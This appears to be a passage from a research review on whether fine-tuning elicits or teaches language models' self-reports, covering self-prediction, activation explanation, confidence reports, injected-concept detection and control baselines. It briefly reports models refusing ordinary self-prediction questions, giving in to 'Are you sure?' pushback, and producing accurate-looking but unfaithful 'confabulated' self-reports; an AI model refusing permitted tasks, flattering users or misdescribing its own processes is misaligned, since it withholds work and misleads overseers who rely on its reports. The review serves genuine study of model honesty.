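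For each of 32 new characters, the researchers tested a pair of models by adding a very small adapter to both the early and the late model. All 64 models chose well, but only those built on the late model reported accurately. The researchers then gradually switched each adapter on and estimated how much each of its parts contributed to the answer. This produced one list of numbers for decisions and another for reports, which they compared using cosine similarity.

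The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The most important layer for reports was 38 in both groups. For decisions, it was 38 in the accurate group and 49 in the inaccurate group. Atkinson and colleagues also kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested them on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect, so the overlap is not just a product of the scoring method.

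The accurate reporters were all built on the late model and the inaccurate ones on the early model, so some other difference between the two models could have produced the gap in similarity. Atkinson and colleagues reduced this problem by looking at 100 characters within only the early model. Similarity was slightly higher for the characters that model reported on more accurately, but the correlation was only 0.197, and the 95% confidence interval began just above zero.

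The scores also overlap too much to classify individual models. Atkinson and colleagues treat high similarity as sufficient evidence that a report is accurate, but low similarity as only weak evidence that it is inaccurate. They note that an accurate reporter with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer without using the process it describes. A stored description of Macbeth's tastes could produce this result.

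The method could help distinguish elicitation from teaching if researchers applied it before and after a fine-tune on reports. Suppose they fine-tuned an open model on the 50 report examples from *Self-Interpretability* and its reports improved. If its decisions and reports had shared much of their computation beforehand, the examples probably changed the model's willingness to report or its use of the scale. A rise in similarity would suggest that the examples had built or strengthened a connection between decisions and reports. The researchers would have to measure the early reports even when these were wrong, but wrong reports can still contain information. In Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, for example, training on choices eventually produced reports that correlated negatively with the choices. Nobody has explained why, but the reports were evidently not random.

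## Comparing a model with others trained on the same answers

A fine-tune can make a model's self-reports accurate because the training labels contain enough information to predict the right answers. To check for this, researchers can record how model A behaves, turn the records into questions with correct answers, and fine-tune both A and a second model, B, on them. Both models then predict A's behaviour in new cases. If B does as well as A, the labels and general knowledge are enough to explain A's success. If A does better, or learns from fewer examples, it is probably drawing on something that B lacks.

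This is often called privileged access, meaning knowledge a model has of itself that an outsider with the same inputs and data would lack. The control also makes bit counts easier to interpret. A and B have to learn the same answer format and base rates, so both counts include that learning, although a model that starts out refusing to answer has more to unlearn.

### Predicting one's own answers

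Binder, Chua and colleagues built *Looking Inward* (2024) around this control. They asked models how they would respond to a given prompt. For example, a model might see a list of animals to continue and have to give the second letter of the animal it would name. In other cases, it had to say whether its answer would start with a vowel, be an even number or favour wealth. Because the model has to give a property of its answer, it can't succeed by just answering the prompt. The researchers got the correct label by giving the model the prompt itself in a separate conversation.

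Training used about 30,000 examples from six datasets. The models then answered the same kinds of question about six other datasets, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy on the new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Some of this gain may have come from refusing less often. Before training, the models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, sometimes replying that a language model cannot predict what it would have said, and the scoring counted each refusal as a mistake.

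Binder and colleagues then trained models to predict each other.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of another model trained on its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o is more capable than Llama, but it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. Llama was also much less accurate at predicting GPT-4o than GPT-4o was, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. GPT-4 also had a clear advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

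GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so more labels did not close the gap with Llama's 48.5% accuracy at predicting itself. Llama's figure comes from training on the full set of 30,000 examples, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly a model learns to predict itself, which one would need to know to tell elicitation from teaching.

The predictions also contained information missing from the labels. Each label gave only the model's most likely answer, but after training to predict itself, Llama also gave fairly accurate probabilities for the second letter of the next animal. Its average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, compared with 21.3 after training to predict another model. But Llama had no clear advantage on two of the four properties tested this way.

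Binder and colleagues tested whether a model's self-predictions would follow a change in its behaviour. They took the version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions among the examples. On prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the first fine-tune had taught the model a fixed description of itself, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often. But training on more of Claude's answers made models lose the ability to predict themselves.

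Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, first computing the answer they would give and then extracting the property. This would explain both the advantage and the response to changed behaviour. Such simulation requires very little self-knowledge. A model that treats the question as a two-step task (continue the list, then take the second letter) will predict itself better than it predicts other models, because the continuation it computes is its own. The model could continue a list before the fine-tune. The training may have taught it to combine the two steps, or only to stop refusing.

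### Where the advantage disappears

The same explanation fits the failures. Most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of their response, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review. These tasks involve long responses, and a model probably can't simulate many words before it produces its first one.

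In other cases training helped, but a second model did just as well. Llama learned to predict whether it would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", with an accuracy of 74.5% against a baseline of 50%. GPT-4o, trained on the same labels, predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy. The improvement in Llama's self-reports is therefore no evidence of privileged access.

Self-prediction training also transferred poorly to other kinds of self-knowledge. On a broad test of models' knowledge about themselves and their situation, the trained GPT-4o scored about the same as a control model trained on similar tasks that didn't involve self-prediction. The exception was predicting its own tokens, a task that closely resembles the training, where its score rose from 26% to 41%. If the fine-tune had removed a general reluctance to make self-reports, the improvement should have been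 broader.

### Learning curves for explaining activations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *Spilling the Beans*, applied the control to activations in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. In their main task, a model receives a vector from the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B and must describe what it represents. If the vector is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The training vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that splits activations into many features, and the labels came from an existing automated method.

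The researchers trained Llama and Qwen3-8B separately on these descriptions. They tested both models on new features and on two kinds of vector that the training had not covered, whole activations and the differences between activations on paired prompts. A language model judged some descriptions against the known label. For the other scores, a second model used the description to predict where the vector would be active, and the researchers correlated its predictions with the real activity.

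The table shows scores out of 100. The figures for 0.8% of the data (1,024 examples per layer, or about 32,000 in all) are calculated from the shares of the final score that Li and colleagues report.

| Vectors described | Llama, untrained | Llama, 0.8% of data | Llama, all data | Qwen, 0.8% of data | Qwen, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New features, judged against the label | 40 | 54 | 76 | 25 | 70 |
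| New features, predicted activity | 36 | 36 | 45 | 10 | 41 |
| Whole activations, predicted activity | 43 | 44 | 50 | 10 | 21 |
| Differences, predicted activity | 21 | 26 | 32 | 8 | 12 |

This experiment directly tests the sample efficiency of learning a kind of self-report, and Llama learned much faster than Qwen. On new features, Qwen nearly caught up once it had all the data, so the labels contained most of the information an outside model needed. On whole activations, Qwen remained far behind, which suggests that what it learned from the labels applied mainly to the kind of vector it had trained on.

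The untrained model's scores are the best evidence of an existing ability. The researchers got them by putting the vector into a prompt in place of a word and asking Llama what the word meant. On whole activations, training on 32,000 examples raised the score by only about one point, and training on the full dataset raised it by seven. The untrained scores are somewhat inflated, because they use the best of five attempts with different vector strengths. Even so, Llama could apparently describe whole activations fairly well before any training. Its descriptions of features improved much more with training, perhaps partly because it learned the style of the labels.

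The comparison with Qwen is flawed, however, because Qwen's activations are organised differently from Llama's. Qwen had to use some of its training examples to learn a linear projection from one to the other, starting from random values. When Li and colleagues trained the much larger Llama-3.1-70B to explain the 8B model, preparing such a projection in advance raised the larger model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. A good part of another model's disadvantage can therefore come from having to read unfamiliar activations.

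Another of their tasks avoids this problem because it uses only text. The model receives a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as "The answer is B", and has to predict whether and how an answer would change without the hint. After training, Qwen predicted its own answers correctly 83.4% of the time, while Llama predicted Qwen's answers correctly 58.1% of the time. When the task was to predict Llama's answers, Llama scored 63.8% and Qwen 56.7%. Before training, Qwen scored only 8.9% on its own answers, mainly because it rarely predicted a change. As in Binder and colleagues' experiment, a model could succeed here by working out what it would answer to the question without the hint.

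In a third task, Li and colleagues replaced some of a model's activations with ones from another prompt and asked how its output would change. Qwen was right about itself 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama. Qwen still scored 59.9% without being given the replacement activations, so its lead can't come only from reading them more easily.

Li and colleagues write both that models have to acquire the ability to explain themselves through fine-tuning and that fine-tuning elicits their explanations. The results could fit both descriptions. Llama's head start on whole activations looks like elicitation, but almost no reports were correct at first on the tasks about changed answers, so fine-tuning might have taught a good deal there.

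### The problem of similar models

A may predict itself better than B does only because B is too different from A. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise this objection to Binder and colleagues' experiment in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data and in many other ways, so each could predict its own behaviour better than the other does without any introspection. A fairer comparison would use a model nearly identical to A.

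Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including copies of OLMo-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to two sentences, only one of which is grammatical:

direct preference = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

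The other measure comes from asking the model which sentence is better English. If models have privileged access to their own probabilities, A's stated preferences should match A's direct preferences better than they match those of a near-copy.

In Song and colleagues' grammar experiment, similar models predicted each other somewhat better than dissimilar ones, but being the same model gave no further advantage. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in a text, gave the same result, even though it included random word sequences, where no answer is correct and models have more room to differ. The grammar experiment could have missed a small advantage, because the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. But once Song and colleagues allowed for similarity, models predicted themselves slightly less well than expected, so there was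 no sign of an advantage.

None of these models had any training in self-prediction. Binder and colleagues also found that untrained models were hardly better at predicting themselves than at predicting others, so the two sets of results are compatible and together suggest that any advantage becomes visible only after training. Song and colleagues mention fine-tuning as one possible reason their results differ from Binder's. Fine-tuning two of the OLMo-2 copies on the preferences of one of them would be informative, because an advantage for that copy would be hard to attribute to dissimilarity between the two.

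Li and colleagues came close to this test. They trained Llama-3-8B to describe the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same architecture and very similar training. Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, scoring 77.0 against 76.2 on new features and 49.3 against 49.7 on whole activations. Across models, descriptions were generally better when the activations were more similar. In another experiment, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B described vectors from the pretrained version better than the pretrained version did, scoring 57.1 against 43.5.

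These results weaken the claim that a model knows itself in a way no other model can. They weaken the case for elicitation less, because a near-twin shares most of the original's internal organisation and so can have the same ability for the same reason. The case for elicitation depends on Llama-3.1-8B and its twin both having started with much of what the task requires, and their lead over Qwen is consistent with that.

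Later results are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by other models that had given the same answer. In every model family, a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour. But the other explanations came only from different families, so the objection about similarity applies here too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites a result in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their answers are) than at predicting other models' temperatures.

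### Confidence reports

Researchers fine-tuned models to report their confidence before they tried most other kinds of self-report. Lin, Hilton and Evans and Kadavath and colleagues published separate early studies in 2022, and Kapoor and colleagues continued this work in 2024. These studies are now mainly of historical interest. According to Binder and colleagues, several early studies found some evidence that the training carried over to new kinds of question. Kadavath and colleagues also compared models' predictions of their own knowledge with predictions by other models. The results, from models about as capable as GPT-3, were mixed but generally positive.

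Confidence is a difficult kind of self-report to study because its accuracy depends on the world as well as the model. A model that assigns high probability to a false answer may have no internal sign of the mistake. A model can also appear to recognize its own limits when it is only detecting which questions are hard in general.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, found that this second problem is serious in models without special training. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When one model was confident about a question and another was not, the confident model was hardly more likely to do better once the researchers allowed for differences in overall ability. A model's confidence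 predicted other models' performance about as well as its own.

Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but the reasoning models had tried to solve those problems while considering whether they could. Moran and Whiting also found that a simple classifier using surface features of the models' written reasoning matched or beat the models' own yes/no judgements on three of the six benchmarks. So the reasoning contained information about uncertainty that the final judgements did not reflect.

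Fine-tuning a model on its graded answers could therefore improve its confidence reports by teaching it more about difficulty in general. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what such training teaches by fine-tuning ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The correlation between confidence and this probability rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics left out of training. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the untrained models stated a percentage in words, while a linear probe read the trained models' confidence from their activations.

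Yax and colleagues also measured consistency, which is high when a model concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

Here, *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when all options are equally likely. Suppose a model assigns 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its probability of being correct is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

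The fine-tune seems to have taught two things at different speeds. Confidence began to follow consistency early in training, and this carried over to unfamiliar subjects. It began to follow accuracy only later, and mostly on questions close to the training data. On new medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, it correlated 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

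This pattern is close to what one would expect if a single fine-tune involved both elicitation and teaching. Consistency is a property of the model's own state, and the model learned to report it quickly and for all kinds of question. An outsider could learn the model's accuracy on particular topics from the same graded answers, and the model took longer to learn this and transferred it poorly. Yax and colleagues compare the two to first-person and third-person knowledge. They also moved the probe to the middle of the network, where confidence still followed consistency but largely stopped following accuracy. This makes it less likely that the probe merely read the answer probabilities the model was about to output.

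Yax and colleagues did not include a control in which a second model is trained to predict the first model's consistency. The first-person interpretation would be stronger with one. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so the second model might predict the first one's consistency from the question alone. If it learned to do so just as fast, the early gain would look more like a result of shared difficulty than of access to an internal state.

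*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) argues most explicitly that training routes an existing signal into confidence reports. It compares Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence with a separate measure of the uncertainty in its answer probabilities. In the pretrained model, the two already agreed more than chance would predict. Agreement improved after instruction tuning and again after fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter.

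The study then tested whether the improvement depended on learning a particular kind of answer. In its Delegate Game, the model decides whether to answer a question or leave it to someone else. Fine-tuning on this game also improved the confidence reports, even though its labels contained only the choice to answer or delegate. The model can't have learned from these labels how to express its uncertainty as a confidence rating, so the two tasks probably share some signal. That signal could also be a better sense of how difficult a question is, which is another reason to train a second model on the same labels.

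The activations behind the confidence reports contained more information about answer uncertainty after training than before. Changing the activations along relevant directions altered the reports but left the accuracy of the answers mostly intact. This fits a latent signal that was only weakly connected to the reports. The measurement before training shows that the fine-tune did not create the whole ability, but the added information suggests that it strengthened this connection rather than only removing a refusal.

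*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) found a related difference without fine-tuning. In the paper's Delegate Game, most models' decisions tracked the uncertainty in their answers more closely than their stated confidence did, after the researchers controlled for surface signs of difficulty. A model can therefore use information about its uncertainty more when it makes decisions than when it reports its confidence.

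### Access and the route to a report

An advantage over other models trained on the same answers is evidence of access, but it doesn't show whether the fine-tune taught the model to use that access to answer. Llama might have been able to predict its own second letters all along and refused to, or the 30,000 examples might have taught it to combine two steps for the first time. It would probably beat GPT-4o in either case, because the control compares the models after training.

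Models can also gain a direct route without any training on reports, as Qwen3-32B did when Atkinson and colleagues kept training it on choices. If researchers fine-tuned the early and late versions of that model on reports and compared each with an outsider trained on the same answers, both might well be more accurate than the outsider, although only the late version had a direct route before the fine-tuning.

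The lack of an advantage is also ambiguous. GPT-4o predicted whether Llama would give in to "Are you sure?" as well as Llama did, but Llama might still have used its own internal state to make the prediction. GPT-4o's success shows only that a model trained on the labels could predict equally well without access to that state.

Researchers would have to adapt the control for injected concepts. A second model that sees only the prompt has no information about which trials contain a vector, so any working detector will beat it. A fairer comparison would give the second model the altered activations, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, and use a model similar enough to the first to interpret them without learning to map them onto its own. If the second model learned to recognise injections from these activations as quickly as the first did from its own, the signal would be easy to learn from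 scratch, and the first model's fast learning would be weak evidence that it had been detecting injections before the fine-tune.

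## Random-label and input-only baselines

Training a second model on the same answers shows whether an outsider could learn them. Researchers can also keep the original model and replace its answers with random ones. The term "random labels" covers several experiments, though. A researcher might shuffle the reports that a model trains on, give a probe meaningless labels to see how much it can memorise, or redefine the internal state that the model has to report. An input-only baseline instead tests whether the right answer can be predicted from the prompt text alone.

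### Shuffling the reports

Suppose a fine-tune contains 500 trials with an injected vector, paired with answers that report a thought, and 500 without one, paired with denials. For a random-label baseline, the researcher randomly shuffles the 1,000 answers across the trials. The model still trains on the same wording, answer lengths and share of "yes" answers, but the answers no longer depend on its activations, so on average they give no information about which trials have an injection.

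On average, half of the shuffled answers are correct by chance, but in a small training set the share can be much higher. With ten trials of each kind, there is about a 9% chance that at least 14 of the 20 answers are correct. Since elicitation may need only a handful of examples, training on such a shuffle could act as a weak version of the real fine-tune. The researcher can prevent this by making exactly half of the answers correct for each kind of trial.

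Shuffling can also change the structure of the data as well as the correctness of the labels. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which examines how models explain their own answers, estimated directions in the activations that represent the answer a hint points to. It then repeated the procedure with the answer options shuffled separately for each training item. The shuffled data linked many more pairs of options than the real data.

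If a model reports injections as accurately after training on shuffled labels as after training on true ones, the true labels can't have taught it how to report them. Before training, the obstacle must have been the answer format or the model's unwillingness to answer. The researcher would still have to ask the model unrelated questions to rule out a bias towards "yes".

If only the true labels work, it is tempting to conclude that they taught the skill. But both elicitation and teaching remain possible, because shuffled labels also train the model to ignore its state. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model without its habit of denial would say "yes" with a probability of 90% after an injection and 10% otherwise. Each shuffled label is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", so the average loss is

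½ × 0.15 + ½ × 3.32 = 1.74 bits

On random labels, a model that ignores its activations and guesses has a loss of only 1 bit, so training pushes the model away from a working detector. On two of their four tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues' weak demonstrations likewise failed to restore a skill that was certainly present.

Testing the model throughout training might help, because an existing ability could appear briefly and vanish before the final test. Suppose the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" starts at −3 with an injection and −6 without one. Training on shuffled labels first has to make "yes" more likely on all trials. If it raises both differences by 4.5, the model says "yes" 82% of the time after an injection and 18% of the time otherwise. Further training then moves both percentages towards 50%.

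### Labels that do not depend on the state

A better control would teach the model to answer without pairing any answer with an internal state. For example, the model could train on questions about itself that it can answer from the conversation, such as whether its last reply contained a number, with "yes" correct half the time. It would practise the format and get used to affirming things about itself. Because no trial would contain an injection, the training wouldn't teach it to ignore one. The affirming preference pairs in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* come close to this control.

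For the task of finding an altered sentence, the researcher could train the model on unaltered sentences with random sentence numbers as answers, which would teach only the format. A tendency to say "yes" couldn't affect the later test with real injections, because the answer is a number.

If either fine-tune made reports as accurate as training on true labels does, that would be good evidence that the model could already report accurately but had been withholding its reports or had not understood the format. Failure to do so would be weaker evidence that training on true labels teaches a new skill, because a tendency to deny injections specifically might survive training on other topics.

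The source of the answers also matters, because answers on unrelated topics can carry a skill from one model to another. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on programming. Then they chose everyday prompts, unrelated to programming, on which the original model was almost undecided between two ordinary words, such as "tie" and "jacket", and recorded which word the copy preferred. Training the original on 5,664 of these one-word answers raised its score on a programming test to 51.2%.

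The gain depended on the match between prompts and answers. In their strictest control, Zhang and colleagues kept the same set of answer words and the same number of disagreements with the original model at each level of difficulty, but paired the answers with different prompts. After training on these pairs, the model scored 45.9%, compared with 46.7% when they trained it on its own original choices.

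If the "unrelated" answers come from a copy of the model that has already learned to report injections, training on them could pass on part of that skill. Answers from a fixed rule or a person would be safer.

### What the main studies used instead

The main self-report fine-tunes lack a run on fully shuffled reports. *Steering Awareness* has none, and neither do Hahami and colleagues. Shenoy and colleagues don't include one in the main experiments on their adapters. Each study has other controls, and a shuffled run would add something different to each.

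A random-label baseline would probably be most informative for *Steering Awareness*. Its training answers came from ten fixed templates, five that reported a thought and five that denied one. Shuffling the answers would show how much of the improvement came from learning to use the templates.

Hahami and colleagues trained some models on random noise vectors but kept the correct sentence numbers, so they randomised the injection rather than the report. Shuffling the numbers would probably just leave accuracy near 10% on their task. They began each training answer with a statement that the model had detected an injected thought, so the model only had to supply the number. Learning the format or overcoming a denial therefore can't explain much of Llama-1B's improvement, which leaves a latent signal or a new skill as the main explanation.

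To build a random-label baseline for Shenoy and colleagues' experiment, a researcher would train an adapter with each description attached to the wrong model. Some of the behaviours that their adapters invent will match a new model by luck, and the adapter trained on mismatched descriptions would show how often this happens.

Some controls in this literature sound like random-label baselines but randomise something else. The shuffled preference pairs in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* randomise judgements about ordinary answers, not self-reports. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, the shuffled labels appear to be answer symbols (digits, letters or words) in a scrambled order, which would test whether a model favours particular symbols.

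### Control tasks and selectivity

Random labels have a longer history in research on probes. A probe can be accurate because the activations contain the property of interest, or because the probe itself has learned the task. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. If "table" gets label 17, it has label 17 in every sentence. The labels follow no pattern, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

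selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with 45 grammatical categories such as noun and verb.

| Probe | Real categories | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with only 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

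The first two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can memorise almost any labelling, so its accuracy reveals less about ELMo. Low selectivity leaves open what the probe is using, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, but it doesn't show that the information is missing.

A fine-tune on shuffled reports can't measure this capacity to memorise, because its labels follow no rule that carries over to new trials. Accuracy on those trials should be near chance however much the adapter can memorise. A proper control task would give each injected concept a fixed but arbitrary answer, such as "yes" for bread and "no" for ocean, and test the same concepts in new prompts. If an adapter scores 95% on real reports and 90% on the arbitrary rule, selectivity is only 5 points, and quick success on real reports is weak evidence that the model already had the ability.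 If it scores 55% on the arbitrary rule, selectivity is 40 points, and the real rule was evidently much easier to learn, though it could still be new to the model.

A high control score also doesn't measure the adapter alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prompts to make a language model act as its own probe. The prompted model learned random labels with 74.5% accuracy, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real grammatical categories. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe tested, although the paper's other tests favored the prompted model. The authors therefore questioned the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Activations identify the word, which is all a random labelling requires. A LoRA adapter can draw on the rest of the network in the same way.

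What to randomise should depend on the suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when transplanted. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising their position. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this second control, so position alone could not explain their performance.

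Researchers could adapt the random-label baseline to test whether a fine-tuned model responds only to the size of its activations. They would take concept vectors and noise vectors of the same size and shuffle the labels among them. A detector that clearly beats one trained on the shuffled labels must be using more than size.

### Redefining the state

Singh and colleagues instead randomised the definition of the state that a model had to report. They required any test of introspection to meet two conditions. The first is privileged access, meaning that the input alone must not reveal the right answer. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the model must represent something about its own representations. Judging the sentiment of a review would not count as introspection, even though the model uses its internal states to do it.

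They started with a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who recorded activations while Llama-3.1-8B read short first-person statements, some about unethical acts. A probe trained to recognise unethical acts defined a direction in the activations, and each statement's position along it determined the statement's label. Given up to 499 labelled statements in a prompt, Llama labelled new ones with accuracy well above chance. Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that Llama could monitor its own activations.

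But a model could also get these labels right by judging whether an act is unethical. Singh and colleagues therefore permuted the ethical labels before training the probe. The new probe's direction was arbitrary, but every statement still had a definite position along it. Unlike shuffled reports, the correct answers still described the model's activations, so a model that could read those activations might have predicted them. Accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-70B and a Qwen model.

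The best reply is that few systems could report an arbitrary combination of their internal values. A model's later layers may not use such a combination, even if they can access states that matter to its behaviour. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, for instance, models could locate injected concepts but not random vectors. The collapse in accuracy removes the original experiment's evidence for introspection, but it doesn't show that the model relied on the text.

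### Classifiers that see only the input

Ji-An and colleagues also used labels based on the directions along which activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict these labels from layer 0, where the model has converted each token into numbers but not yet combined it with its context. With the same number of examples, the classifiers matched or beat Llama's reports.

Singh and colleagues applied the same test to a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a prompt contradicts something the model knows, for example by calling Rome the capital of France. Steinmetz Yalon's team measured how strongly the activations encoded the true and the false answer, divided each measurement into three levels, and had models predict the level. Singh's team gave their classifiers only the layer-0 representations of two names, without the prompt that created the conflict.

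| Accuracy | Llama-3-70B, true answer | Llama-3-70B, false answer | Gemma-3-27B, true answer | Gemma-3-27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reports | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier given "France" and "Rome" | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier given "Paris" and "Rome" | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, which trained on about 450 examples while the models saw 30. It shows that the names contain enough information to predict the labels, but it doesn't establish that the models could have extracted that information from 30 examples, or that they did. Singh and colleagues accept that other versions of these experiments might still require privileged access.

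Input-only baselines also have to be simple to be informative. In an ordinary conversation, the text and the weights determine all of a model's activations, so an exact copy could compute any of its states from the input. If a copy counted as an input-only baseline, no report about a naturally occurring state could beat it. A layer-0 classifier is a useful baseline because it reproduces little of the model's computation.

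A classifier that reads only the prompt can't find an injected vector, but the rest of the conversation can still make a report look better than it is. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* therefore compared reports made with an injected emotion to reports based on the text alone. In the most favourable condition, Llama named the emotion in 4 of 120 trials with the injection and in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone. The injection had a clearer effect on whether Llama reported any change. It reported a change only with the injection in 8 trials, and only without it in none.

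### Injected thoughts and manipulated prompts

Singh and colleagues' manipulated prompts, which tell a model that it is obsessed with a concept, misled Gemma-3-27B too. When the only options were an injected thought or no intervention, the model reported an injection in 10.9% of trials with one, none of the ordinary trials, and 48.5% of trials in which only the prompt had changed. Without the manipulated prompts, its results would look like modest but reliable detection.

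Those errors are partly understandable, since the model had no option to answer that the prompt had been manipulated. But adding that option didn't solve the problem. With the main wording, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen-3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

This failure may be weak evidence about introspection. The model could have identified the manipulated prompts without any self-knowledge, because the instruction to be obsessed was visible in them. A model that misses it may have misunderstood the question.

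The injections were also unusually early. Singh and colleagues injected at the layer where each model detected injections best, which was layer 2 of 80 for Llama-3.1-70B. A concept added so early may affect the model much as the word itself would. Lindsey's best results came from injections about two thirds of the way through the model, where confusion with the prompt might be less likely.

Llama-3.1-70B also did better with a second wording, which presented the task as a conversation:

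| What happened | Model reports nothing | Model reports an injection | Model reports a manipulated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because the model described injections as manipulated prompts almost as often as it described them correctly. But the model reported an injection more than twice as often when there was one as when only the prompt had changed, so its answers seem to contain some information about the source, although the rates varied widely between concepts.

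Another experiment by Lindsey fits poorly with Singh and colleagues' suggestion that models may only notice irregularity in general. Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually apologised for a mistake, but it did so less often if Lindsey had injected the matching concept beforehand. The injection thus made the model treat the word as less irregular. This still may not involve second-order computation, since the injection could simply have made the word seem to fit.

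Singh and colleagues make some of these concessions themselves. They accept that a model could monitor what its states contain without identifying where they came from, and that it could learn to tell injections from prompts without representing its states at all. They claim only that Lindsey's original test can't establish introspection, not that the models lack it.

### Whether training installs a new mechanism

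Singh and colleagues left out fine-tuned models because training may install a mechanism specific to the task. In their appendix, they raise this doubt about three of the main positive results: models that predict their own behaviour, models that report random preferences, and *Steering Awareness*. They think such studies show which self-reports training can induce rather than what the model could already do.

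This is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that training did install one, since Singh and colleagues did not fine-tune any models. The same doubt applies to the models they tested, which had already been post-trained.

*Steering Awareness* already makes some simple mechanisms unlikely. Its fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B rejected 94% of noise vectors that were as large as the concept vectors, so it had learned more than a threshold on size. It still named the injected concept 89% of the time when the prompt asked about a different one, and 70% of the time when the system prompt said that the conversation was about another concept. In the system-prompt test, it never named that other concept instead. However, a quarter of the detection examples in training paired an injection with a misleading prompt, so the model may have learned there to resist such prompts.

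In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that a fine-tune can do more than teach a model a fixed description of itself. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how its answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were missing. The training explanations described the original model and stayed fixed during training. A second loss term kept the model's behaviour close to the original, but some of it still drifted.

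On new questions where the original and trained models behaved differently, the explanations matched the trained model's behaviour in 79% and 82% of cases on two sycophancy tests, and in 63% on refusals. The labels therefore only had to be roughly right. Explanations from similar models in other families often worked too, provided they agreed closely enough with the model's behaviour during training. Fully shuffled labels would not agree that closely.

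Guo and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts. Swaps that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89. When they trained the model without the second loss term, the correlation was 0.53, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one. So the explanations seem to draw on the computation that produces the answer, though how much depends on the training. The model is therefore unlikely to be repeating a memorised description, but it remains unclear whether it could have given such explanations before the training.

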